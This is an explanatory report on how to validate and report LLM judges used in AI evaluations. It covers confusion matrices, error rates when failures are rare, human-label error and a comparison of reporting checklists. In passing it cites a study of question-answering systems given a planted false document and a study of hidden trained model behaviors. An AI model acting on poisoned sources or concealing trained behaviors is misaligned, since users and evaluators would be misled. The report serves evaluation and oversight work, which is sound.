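Researchers who cannot collect enough labels should say so. In *Architecture Matters*, Korn (2026) tested four ways of building systems that search documents to answer questions. Their answers came in very different formats, and Korn acknowledges that the 384 labeled responses were too few to check whether the judge treated the systems equally. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues had people check the judges in only one part of their study, and they caution that comparisons elsewhere in it are valid only if the judges' errors were similar in each condition.

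Evaluators should print the counts for each model, even when the numbers are small, because readers can add separate counts together but cannot split a pooled matrix. The same applies to languages, types of attack and any other groups the evaluation compares.

### More than two labels

With several categories, the confusion matrix has a row and a column for each one. Evaluators can calculate recall and precision for each category by treating it as the positive class and everything else as negative. Korn's study had seven categories. Its systems answered questions after someone had planted a false document among their sources, and an LLM judge classified the answers. The published recall, precision and number of human labels for each category are enough to recover these counts:

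| Category | Human labels | Judge labels | Both | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident and correct | 210 | 199 | 189 | 90% | 95% |
| Correct, and points out the conflict | 16 | 33 | 16 | 100% | 48% |
| Correct but uncertain | 13 | 5 | 2 | 15% | 40% |
| Presents both answers | 56 | 63 | 47 | 84% | 75% |
| Incorrect but uncertain | 3 | 2 | 2 | 67% | 100% |
| Confident and incorrect | 57 | 61 | 55 | 96% | 90% |
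| No answer | 29 | 21 | 21 | 72% | 100% |

The judge and the human labels agreed on 332 of the 384 responses (86.5%). More than half of the responses were confident and correct, so the overall figure depends mostly on that category. The judge identified only 2 of the 13 answers that were correct but uncertain. With so few cases, the 95% interval for that recall is wide (4% to 42%), but even its upper limit is far below 86.5%.

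Korn also merged the two uncertain categories with their confident counterparts, which raised agreement to 88.0% (338 responses) but removed only six of the 52 disagreements. The judge still misclassified at least five of the 11 uncertain but correct answers it had missed before the merge, so it was not just confusing confidence with uncertainty.

Whether merging categories is reasonable depends on what the paper claims. If "incorrect" is the positive class and all other categories count as negative, the judge's sensitivity is at least 95% and its specificity is about 98%. These figures support claims about how often the systems gave wrong answers. But the judge was right in only 16 of the 33 cases where it labeled a system as having pointed out a conflict. Korn therefore treats the published rates for this behavior as upper limits and estimates that the true rates are about half as high.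 Halving is a rough correction, because precision may differ between the four systems. Researchers should print the original matrix along with any merged one, so that readers can regroup the categories for other questions.

A judge that gives scores creates a similar choice, because its pass/fail matrix depends on the threshold. Judges A and B could even be the same judge. Suppose it had rated the severity of the 500 outputs from 1 to 3:

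| Severity score | Harmful outputs | Harmless outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30 | 5 |
| 2 | 18 | 18 |
| 1 | 2 | 427 |

If only a score of 3 counts as a flag, the judge catches 30 failures and raises 5 false alarms, exactly like Judge A. If a score of 2 also counts, it catches 48 and raises 23 false alarms, like Judge B. Percent agreement is 95% either way. Printing the table of scores lets readers see the effect of a different threshold. Evaluators should still choose their own threshold before they see the validation results, because picking the best one afterwards makes the judge look better than it is.

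### Testing the published label on new outputs

*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors* validates its final labels with a human check, but only for single responses. Its main score instead counts a prompt as a success if any of five responses describes the trained behavior.

The any-of-five rule can magnify a judge's errors. If a judge accepts 5% of wrong responses, and its errors are independent, it will accept at least one response in a set of five wrong ones 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%, of the time. The same problem affects a safety test that counts an attack as successful if any of several attempts works. Validation on single responses is still useful, but evaluators should also have people label some complete sets of five.

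The validation set should not contain outputs that the evaluators used to write or adjust the judge's prompt. Suppose they try 20 prompts on 50 failures, and each prompt has a true sensitivity of 80%. If the prompts' errors are independent, the highest-scoring one will catch about 90% by luck. Prompts tend to share some errors, which makes the effect smaller, but the winning prompt will still usually look better than it is. *Dear Algo* avoided this by fixing the judge's configuration and excluding records that were in its pilot samples.

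Keeping the judge's own labels is also essential. *Four Ledgers, Not One Score* (Chang and Zhu, 2026) describes a project that planted 69 errors in synthetic patient-care notes. Reviewers of some of the notes confirmed 22 planted errors, rejected 9, and added 79 errors of their own. Because the project's software called the planted errors "judgeCards", a standard scoring function would have reported 71.0% precision and 21.8% recall for an LLM judge, although the project had no record of what any judge had found.

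The scoring function also returned a perfect score when there was nothing to score. Chang and Zhu recommend printing "NA" with the counts instead. If a validation set contains no failures, the report should list sensitivity as unknown.

### When the human labels may be wrong

Sensitivity and specificity count every difference from the reference labels as the judge's error, even when the human grader was wrong. This matters most when failures are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 outputs are harmful, and a perfect judge flags exactly those 10. If the human graders find all 10 but also label 2% of the harmless outputs as harmful, there will be about 30 reference failures, and the judge's apparent sensitivity will be about 33%. With a base rate of 10%, the same human error rate would give an apparent sensitivity of 85%.

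A judge's measured sensitivity can be low because people wrongly labeled some outputs as failures. One remedy is to have another grader, who cannot see the judge's verdicts, recheck every output that people labeled as a failure. This removes many of these errors without favoring the judge, whereas rechecking only the outputs where the judge and the labels disagree would favor it. The recheck does not find failures that the original graders missed.

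Researchers often justify LLM judges by their correlation with human ratings. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* that this correlation is good evidence only if the human ratings measure the right thing. They cite earlier reviews that found vague instructions and inconsistent definitions in human evaluations.

Their main example is SummEval, a set of human ratings of news summaries that researchers often use to validate judges. The original raters compared five summaries at a time and rated fluency from 1 to 5. Later papers asked LLM judges to rate single summaries from 1 to 3 or from 1 to 100, or to choose between two summaries. One paper did not define fluency. When a judge disagrees with the human ratings in such a test, it may be because the judge was asked a different question from the human raters.

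The argument applies most strongly to reusing old labels. Evaluators can avoid much of the problem by giving the judge and the graders the same definitions, scale and material, and by publishing the instructions. They still have to show that the definitions fit their claim, because a judge and a person can both apply a poor definition of "harmful" consistently and reach the wrong answer.

### When more than one label is reasonable

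Some outputs have no single correct label. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, studied tasks in which a rater might consider both "toxic" and "not toxic" reasonable. Most validation studies force raters to choose one. Raters and judges may choose differently when both labels seem reasonable, so a judge can seem inaccurate even if it interprets the output as the raters do.

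Guerdan and colleagues suggest letting raters select every reasonable option or adding a "maybe" option. In their simulations, one rating per item with such an option was as useful for choosing a judge as three forced choices. But using a single rating was risky in general, because it led to a different decision from the full population of raters on 30% of items.

They also compared five LLM judges on online comments that people had rated for toxicity. The usual method, which compares each judge's labels with the most common human label, selected a judge that performed 34% worse than the best one. This result depends on a guess. The data combined "not toxic" and "hard to say", so the researchers had to assume what share of the raters in this group would also have accepted "toxic" as reasonable. If the share was 20% or less, the usual method selected the best judge. At 30%, it selected one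 that made the same decision as the human raters on 55% of comments, while another judge did so on 84%. The study therefore shows that forced choices can lead researchers to pick a poor judge, but not how often this happens.

To address these problems, the report should include each human grader's labels, the agreement between graders, and the rule for settling differences.

Individual labels matter because the choice of graders can change the result. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors*, the judge's kappa was 0.61 with the first author but 0.31 with the majority of three volunteers. The first author probably understood the categories better, but may have shared assumptions with whoever wrote the judge's instructions. The volunteers' figure also excludes ties, which leaves 82 of the 100 responses. Ties are likely to be difficult cases, so reports should say how many there were.

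Agreement between people helps readers tell whether a judge made errors or the question was ambiguous. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues used LLM judges to decide whether AI-written reviews had identified a known contradiction in a research paper. Two of the authors checked reviews without seeing the judges' verdicts, and agreed with each other with a kappa of 0.898. Both confirmed only 10 of the 19 reviews that the judges had accepted and people could decide. Since the two authors rarely disagreed, ambiguity is an unlikely explanation, and the judges were probably too lenient.

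The rule for settling disagreements between graders also needs to match the purpose of the test. If any credible sign of danger should count, one grader's "harmful" label may be enough. For a claim about what most people find toxic, a majority vote is more appropriate. Evaluators should choose the rule before they compare the labels with the judge's verdicts.

### A one-table report

Nearly all of this information fits in one table. In the example below, one model produces 10,000 outputs, and two human graders each label the same random sample of 500, none of which were used to tune either judge. The graders don't see the judges' verdicts, and a third grader settles any disagreement. The confusion matrices are those of Judges A and B, and the figures for the graders are invented.

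| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs in the evaluation | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Random sample with human labels | 500 | 500 |
| Outputs on which both graders agreed | 485 (kappa 0.83) | 485 (kappa 0.83) |
| Harmful: flagged / passed | 30 / 20 | 48 / 2 |
| Harmless: flagged / passed | 5 / 445 | 23 / 427 |
| Sensitivity | 60% (46% to 72%) | 96% (87% to 99%) |
| Specificity | 98.9% (97.4% to 99.5%) | 94.9% (92.4% to 96.6%) |
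| Failure rate from human labels alone | 10.0% (7.7% to 12.9%) | 10.0% (7.7% to 12.9%) |
| Judged failure rate, all outputs | 7.0% | 14.2% |
| Corrected failure rate (PPI) | 10.0% (8.0% to 12.0%) | 10.0% (8.0% to 12.0%) |

The ranges are 95% intervals. A note under the table should give the exact version of each judge, its prompt and its threshold. If the evaluation covers several models, the table should have a column for each model. If the evaluators did not sample at random, the table should give the raw counts, the size of each group and the weighted estimates.

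### Releasing the individual labels

The strongest form of disclosure is a file with one row for each labeled output. Each row would contain an identifier, the evaluated model, the prompt identifier, the output's probability of being sampled, the judge's score and label, and every human grader's label.

Readers could use such a file to answer questions that they cannot answer from the table. In the example, the two graders both labeled 43 outputs harmful and disagreed about 15. The table has 50 failures because the third grader chose "harmful" for seven of the 15. There would be 58 if either grader's vote were enough and 43 if both had to agree. The printed counts do not show how many of the disputed outputs each judge flagged, so readers cannot calculate its sensitivity under either rule. With individual labels, they could do so, and could also change the threshold, compare prompts, or calculate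 intervals that allow for related outputs.

If other researchers have the outputs, they can also reuse the labels to test new judges, as Dev and colleagues did with HarmBench. A file of totals is much less useful. Chang and Zhu published their counts and a program that reproduces their percentages, but acknowledge that readers cannot use these to repeat the extraction from the private database.

Evaluators who have to withhold the outputs can still publish the labels, replacing the text and the graders' names with random identifiers, so that outsiders can check every calculation. If the outputs are public, future judges could be trained on them and their labels, and would then seem more accurate than they are. To guard against this, evaluators can keep some labeled outputs private and use them to test new judges.

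## What the reporting checklists ask for

Five recent documents tell evaluators how to check an LLM judge or report the check, and none asks for the confusion matrix. Two explicitly accept a single coefficient, and the other three leave the choice of statistic to the evaluator. The medical standard for studies of diagnostic tests does ask for the full matrix. The usual reasons for flexibility are good reasons not to demand many human labels, but weak reasons to omit the matrix when evaluators already have the labels.

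### A coefficient or an explanation

Eight researchers wrote *STREAM (ChemBio)* for developers who publish model reports and for outsiders who assess them. They include staff of METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and SecureBio, a biosecurity organization. They consulted 23 experts from governments, civil society, universities and AI companies. Each criterion has a minimum, which earns half a point, and a stricter requirement, which earns a full point. Three criteria apply when a model grades the answers:

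| Criterion | Half a point | Full point |
|---|---|---|
| Judge model | The name of the model | Whether the evaluators modified it, and how |
| Grading process | A brief description of the instructions and of how the judge assessed answers | An example prompt, whether the judge graded each answer more than once, and how the evaluators combined the grades |
| Validation | Whether the evaluators compared the judge with human experts, another judge or neither, plus the number and qualifications of any experts | A summary statistic, and whether the comparison covered all the outputs or a subset |

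The standard suggests Cohen's kappa, Spearman correlation or Krippendorff's alpha. Krippendorff's alpha is an agreement coefficient that works with more than two raters and with graded scores. A developer that did no validation can also earn the full point by briefly explaining why.

That last rule fits the purpose of the standard, though it looks lenient. The standard is meant to score the quality of the reporting, not of the test. A report can meet it even if the evaluation is badly flawed, as long as outsiders have the information to see the flaws. A plain statement that nobody checked the judge gives them that information.

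A single agreement coefficient may not show how well a judge performs. In Zhang and Coston's study, a judge that approved all 105 explanations, including the three inaccurate ones, had a percent agreement of 97.1% and a kappa of zero. Reporting either figure would seem to earn the full point, but the two would give readers opposite impressions of the judge.

The standard includes a model answer for each criterion. In the model answer for validation, three experts with doctorates in microbiology grade a random 10% of the responses (192 of 1,920). Their average Spearman correlation with the judge is about 0.8, and they report "no egregious errors". The answer describes the sample well, but the correlation doesn't show whether the judge's scores are too high or too low.

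That can matter a lot, because the standard also asks developers to state which scores would show that a model has or lacks a dangerous capability. In one example, a score below 60% on a multiple-choice test is strong evidence that the model lacks the capability. That test doesn't need a judge, but an open-ended test with the same threshold might. If the judge scored answers six points too low on average, a model with a true score of 64% would get 58% and fall below the threshold, and the correlation could still be 0.8.

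The standard also calls for reporting how well human graders agreed with each other if they grade the test, but not if they only check the judge. Comparing the judge with a second LLM can earn as much credit as comparing it with experts, although the two models may share blind spots.

Under the standard, only information in the model report counts, so a developer can't rely on a validation in the paper that introduced the benchmark unless the model report repeats the results.

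### Forty-five questions about a judge

The longest checklist is by Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026), in *LLJ Cards*. It is for researchers and practitioners who use LLM judges for any purpose, and its examples come from text summarization, safety training and data labeling. The 45 questions fall on five cards:

| Card | Questions | Most relevant to validation |
|---|---|---|
| Context | 1–9 | Who will use the evaluation, and the background of the people running it |
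| Evaluation criteria | 10–18 | How the users chose and validated the criteria |
| Prototyping | 19–27 | How they built the test set, whether it includes hard cases, which prompts they tried, and whether they tested validity and reliability |
| Pipeline | 28–37 | The judge's version, the date of access, its settings and the full prompt |
| Evaluation | 38–45 | Which metrics they used, whether they present non-aggregated results, and what harm incorrect results could cause |

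Chehbouni and colleagues observe that users typically validate a judge by correlating its scores with a reference, which covers only one aspect of validity. They also object to the common assumption that earlier studies have settled whether a judge works in a new setting. But the cards do not specify a statistic to use instead of correlation.

The question about non-aggregated results is the closest to a request for a confusion matrix. The accompanying text recommends "disaggregated results and statistical analysis if appropriate", but doesn't specify how to divide the results. A user could truthfully answer yes after reporting either a full matrix for each evaluated model or a list of average scores by topic.

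Other questions would be useful in any checklist. One is whether users report the results of the tuning phase, which would show how many prompts they tried before choosing the best. Another is what harm incorrect results could cause. For a safety evaluation, a serious answer has to consider whether missed failures or false alarms are worse, but no question covers how often the judge makes each kind of error. The questions also don't directly cover how many outputs people labeled or who the human graders were.

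Chehbouni and colleagues recommend building a test set from a random sample and difficult cases. This is a good way to find weaknesses early, but the combined results would not give the judge's normal error rates. Suppose a judge catches 90% of ordinary failures and 50% of difficult ones, and a tenth of the failures in the full evaluation are difficult. Its overall sensitivity is 86%, but a test set with equal numbers of ordinary and difficult failures would give 70%. Users should therefore report results for the two groups separately.

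### Two checklists for language research

The survey by Yang and colleagues, which found that only about 37% of papers using a judge compared it with people, ends with a checklist of six questions for researchers in language generation. Two of the questions concern judges, and one of those is whether the researchers validated the judge against human judgments. If a public set of human ratings covers the quality they want to measure, researchers should report the judge's correlation with those ratings. Otherwise, they should have people label a subset for each quality and report "appropriate correlation or agreement metrics".

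The other question asks whether human experts still grade sensitive qualities and those on which the judge correlates poorly with people. This is sensible, but researchers can only follow it if their validation reveals where the judge is weak. In a safety evaluation with few failures, a weak judge could still have high percent agreement, so researchers might never switch to human grading.

This checklist's main strength is checking each quality separately. Its main weakness is that it lets researchers use public ratings instead of new labels, even though the original raters may have answered a different question from the one given to the judge, as with SummEval.

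*Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* is stricter about borrowed evidence. Its checklist for authors and reviewers asks whether the authors validated the judge in every language they used it for, and whether the paper clearly states which languages they did not check.

In one surveyed paper, researchers translated MT-Bench into Arabic and used GPT-4 to grade the answers. As quantitative evidence that the judge was reliable, they gave its roughly 85% agreement with people on the original English questions. They did not compare any of its verdicts on the Arabic answers with human verdicts.

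A judge chosen on results in one language can also be the wrong choice for another. A second surveyed paper compared judges by balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity. In English, GPT-4o was best, and the Llama and Qwen models were 6 to 8 percentage points behind. In the other European languages, Qwen was best and GPT-4o was 1 to 3 points behind. Balanced accuracy summarizes performance better than percent agreement when failures are rare, because it gives both classes equal weight. But it doesn't show whether a judge's weakness is in sensitivity or specificity.

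The multilingual checklist asks for more information about the human graders than the other documents. It asks authors to explain how they chose the graders and to describe the graders' language skills, expertise, pay and conflicts of interest. It also asks for "statistical confidence estimates for each language", but it is unclear whether these should describe the judge's accuracy or the evaluated models' scores. The checklist does not specify a measure of agreement.

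### A record that collects existing results

In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) argue that forms and checklists demand a lot of effort, duplicate work across teams, and have not been widely used. Their system instead gathers published information about models, benchmarks and results into a common record. They based the underlying framework on a review of 52 papers and tested it through interviews with evaluators, engineers and policy staff.

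"Scoring & validation" is one of the framework's item groups, but evaluators do not have to fill in every field. Reuel and colleagues call the framework "permissive" because even a partly completed record is easier to compare than an ordinary report. They also left out decisions that usually go unreported, such as pilot runs, because asking for them would discourage people from using the framework.

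A claim such as "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH" could refer to several versions of the benchmark. The system's record traces the score through five levels to a particular set of questions, subset and scoring rule, so warnings about missing information apply to a particular model and score, not to the benchmark in general. This is useful for judge validation because evaluators could attach a judge's confusion matrix in the same way, so that readers would not mistake a validation on one model or subset for a validation of the whole benchmark.

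### Guidance from governments

*Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (July 2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is the most authoritative of the five documents. The network's members are the European Union and nine countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan. The guidance is mainly for independent evaluators who assess models for governments and businesses.

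The International Network asks evaluators to validate automated scoring against human judgments "on a representative sample". It calls this one of the most important procedural differences between human and automated grading. It asks for the same validation when LLMs search records of a test for signs of cheating. Evaluators may also consider using several judges, calculating agreement between raters, and applying prediction-powered inference, which uses human labels to correct a failure rate estimated by an LLM judge.

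Some of these methods require a representative sample, but such a sample may contain too few failures. If 1% of outputs are failures, a random sample of 200 will contain two on average and has a 13% chance of containing none. Evaluators could follow the guidance and still learn almost nothing about the judge's sensitivity. Anyone relying on the validation therefore needs to know how many failures the sample contained, but the guidance does not include this number among the items to report.

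The guidance notes that one kind of error can matter more than another. In its example, a company using AI to screen job applicants has to decide whether to prioritize recall, to avoid missing strong candidates, or precision, to exclude weak ones. But the guidance doesn't apply this distinction to judges by asking for their false negative and false positive rates.

It also advises evaluators to tune their prompts and settings on separate data from the final evaluation. As a starting point, it suggests using 70% to 80% of the test questions for tuning and 20% to 30% for the final evaluation. These proportions would be a poor choice for the human labels used to validate a judge. With 500 labels and a 10% failure rate, a 30% share would contain about 15 failures. If the judge caught 12 of them, the 95% interval for its sensitivity would run from 55% to 93%. The guidance warns that the absolute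 size of each set matters more than the percentages.

The guidance recommends keeping the judge's logs as well as the evaluated model's, and recording the model version, provider, prompt templates and scoring settings. It also recommends reporting results with a measure of uncertainty. These practices would make later checks much easier, but the guidance does not recommend publishing the logs.

It mainly covers tests of what models can do, a narrower scope than its title suggests. It excludes attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, tests of how a model tends to behave, and the interpretation of results. Many safety evaluations that rely on judges therefore fall outside it.

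The Network builds on work by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In January 2026, NIST announced a draft, NIST AI 800-2, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* and invited comments until the end of March. The practices are voluntary, and the draft is mainly for technical staff at organizations that evaluate AI. One of its three main sections covers analyzing and reporting results. The Network's July guidance still linked to the January draft.

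### What medicine asks of a diagnostic test

A study that compares an LLM judge with human labels is structured much like one that compares a medical test with a definitive diagnosis. Medical studies of this kind have a reporting standard, and its current version, *STARD 2015* by Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, lists 30 items.

Two of the items address the main gap in the AI checklists. One is a cross-tabulation of the test's results, or their distribution, against those of the reference standard. For a pass/fail judge, this is the confusion matrix. The other is estimates of accuracy with a measure of their precision, such as 95% confidence intervals.

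Several other items would reveal problems that a good-looking matrix can hide. Applied to a judge, they would ask:

- whether the evaluators chose the outputs at random or for convenience
- whether the human graders could see the judge's verdicts
- whether the evaluators set the judge's threshold in advance
- what happened to missing and unclear results
- how the evaluators decided on the sample size

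STARD also asks for a diagram showing how many participants received each test. A similar diagram for a judge would alert readers to verification bias.

Following all 30 STARD items would be excessive for many AI papers. STARD is for studies whose main purpose is to measure a test's accuracy, while the validation of a judge is often one paragraph in a paper about something else. But that paragraph could still include the table and the confidence intervals.

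Neither TRIPOD-LLM, the reporting guideline for medical studies of LLMs, nor CHART, the guideline for studies of chatbots that give health advice, yet has an item dedicated to automated judges. Some authors may still describe their judge under the general items on evaluation.

### The requirements compared

The table compares the five AI documents with STARD. It leaves out NIST's draft and *Evaluation Cards*, which does not require evaluators to fill in particular fields.

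| Item | *STREAM (ChemBio)* | Chehbouni and colleagues | Multilingual checklist | Yang and colleagues | International Network | STARD 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample and selection | All outputs or a subset | How users built the test set | At least a subset in each language | Subset for each quality, or public ratings | Representative sample | Selection method and planned size |
| Grader qualifications | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | Only as part of describing the reference standard |
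| Agreement between human graders | Only if people grade the test | No | Asks whether authors considered disagreement | No | Agreement between raters, optional | No dedicated item |
| Confusion matrix | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Class-conditional error rates | No | No | No | No | No | Readers can calculate them from the matrix |
| Confidence intervals | For the model's score | "If appropriate" | For each language | No | For the evaluation's results | For the test's accuracy |
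| Breakdown by evaluated model | No | Some breakdown, unspecified | By language | By quality | No | Any analyses of variation |
| Judge version and prompt | Model name and example prompt | Yes | No | No | Yes, in stored records | Enough detail to repeat the test |
| Item-level data | One example question and answer | No | No | No | Evaluators keep logs | No |

Only STARD asks for the matrix. *STREAM (ChemBio)* and Yang and colleagues explicitly accept a single coefficient. The other three documents do not specify a statistic, so a coefficient would also meet their requirements.

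None of the AI documents asks for a separate validation of the judge on each evaluated model. This may be the most serious omission for readers who want to compare models, since a judge that misses more of one model's failures can make that model look safer. STARD's item on variation only partly addresses this, because it asks researchers to describe such analyses only if they did any.

The documents in the table also complement each other. A report that followed all five would describe the human graders, the judge's exact version, its prompt, and its performance in each language and on each quality, but it could still omit the four numbers that show how often the judge misses failures.

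### How far the case for flexibility goes

Judges give several kinds of verdict, which is a natural reason for a checklist not to require one statistic. Kappa suits pass/fail labels, while a correlation may suit scores. A checklist could still require a cross-tabulation of the judge's verdicts against human ones, because the rows and columns can be any labels. Scores from 1 to 5 would give a five-by-five table. For choices between two answers, the table would show how often the judge and the human chose the first answer, the second or a tie. It would not give a sensitivity, because neither choice is a failure, but it would show whether the judge chose the first answer more often than people did.

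Evaluators would need to group scores from 0 to 100 into bands, or they could plot them. STARD allows this because it accepts the distribution of results. A clearer exception is a judge that only ranks models, for which a list of each model's human and judge scores would be more useful than a table of individual verdicts.

The time that expert labels take is a stronger argument. *STREAM (ChemBio)* is meant to add little work for safety teams beyond what a rigorous evaluation already involves, and most of its criteria call for a description of what developers have done. In the standard's example of human grading, experts spend an average of eight minutes on each question. At that rate, three experts would need about 77 hours in total to each grade the 192 responses in its example of judge validation.

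However, the evaluators also need those labels to calculate the correlation, and once they have them, making the table takes a few minutes. The cost argument therefore counts against requiring a minimum number of labels, but hardly against requiring evaluators to tabulate the labels they have. Readers could also see from a table with only three failures, but not from a coefficient, how little the evaluators know about the judge's sensitivity.

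Sensitive content is rarely a reason to withhold totals. If even the totals could help an attacker, developers can withhold them without losing credit under *STREAM (ChemBio)*, provided they share them with an independent organization, such as a government AI safety institute, and publish its statement.

A fixed table would also serve two of the standard's other design goals, which are to prevent superficial compliance and to have independent reviewers reach similar conclusions about the same report. To test the second goal, five people scored two model reports with a nearly final version of the standard, and the wording was clarified afterward. Reviewers can easily agree on whether a report contains a table, but they may disagree about whether kappa or percent agreement is an "appropriate summary statistic" when failures are rare. A developer can then choose whichever looks better.

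The remaining objection is that a stricter checklist might put people off. Reuel and colleagues make this argument about documentation in general, and it deserves some weight, since a modest checklist that people use is better than a thorough one they ignore. As a compromise, the half-point system in *STREAM (ChemBio)* could award half a point for a single coefficient and a full point for the cross-tabulation. Developers would still get credit for partial information, but reporting only 97.1% agreement would no longer fully meet the standard.

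### Whether checklists change practice

There is little direct evidence on whether these AI checklists work. Four of the five documents date from 2026, and there appear to be no before-and-after studies of them. The 2025 audit that applied *STREAM (ChemBio)* to three model reports provides only a baseline, because the developers had published those reports before the standard came out.

Reuel and colleagues provide a much larger baseline. They applied their system to about 102,000 results from 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks:

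| Finding | Share |
|---|---|
| Combinations of model, benchmark and metric that lack at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test | 96.5% |
| Median completeness of a benchmark's documentation | 10.7% |
| Pairs of model and benchmark with results from only one party | 98.2% |
| Scores from several organizations that differ by more than the study's 5% threshold | 51.9% |

The basic details are settings such as the prompt template and the maximum answer length. When a developer and an outside organization had both reported on the same model and benchmark, the outside reports contained 16.6% of these details and the developers' reports contained none.

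These figures show that voluntary reporting leaves large gaps, but they do not measure how well developers follow a checklist they have agreed to use. Some of the missing details may appear in the original publications but not in the databases the system draws from. The figures are also not specific to judges. Different prompts, settings and model versions could explain many of the disagreements between organizations, and different judges could explain others. Readers cannot tell these causes apart without knowing how each organization graded the answers.

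NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, provides a more encouraging example. It introduced a reproducibility checklist in 2019. Pineau and colleagues reported in *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* that about three-quarters of accepted papers that year linked to their code, compared with about half the year before. The conference also began encouraging authors to submit code that year, so the increase can't be attributed to the checklist alone.

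STARD has a longer record. Korevaar and colleagues (2015), in *Reporting Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, examined how well studies followed the original 25-item version, which came out in 2003:

| Year of publication | Average number of items reported, out of 25 |
|---|---|
| 2000 | 11.9 |
| 2004 | 13.6 |
| 2012 | 15.3 |

Reporting improved, but nine years after the STARD standard appeared, the average study still left out almost ten items. There was no comparison group of studies unaffected by STARD, so some of the improvement might have happened without it.

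Journals and conferences can also ask for a missing table before accepting a paper, whereas most developers decide for themselves when a model report is ready. Outside reviewers can apply similar pressure by scoring published reports, which *STREAM (ChemBio)* makes possible, and regulators could too. According to the International Network, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A regulator could reasonably ask how a developer knows that its judge is accurate, but these broad terms do not specify which figures the developer should provide.
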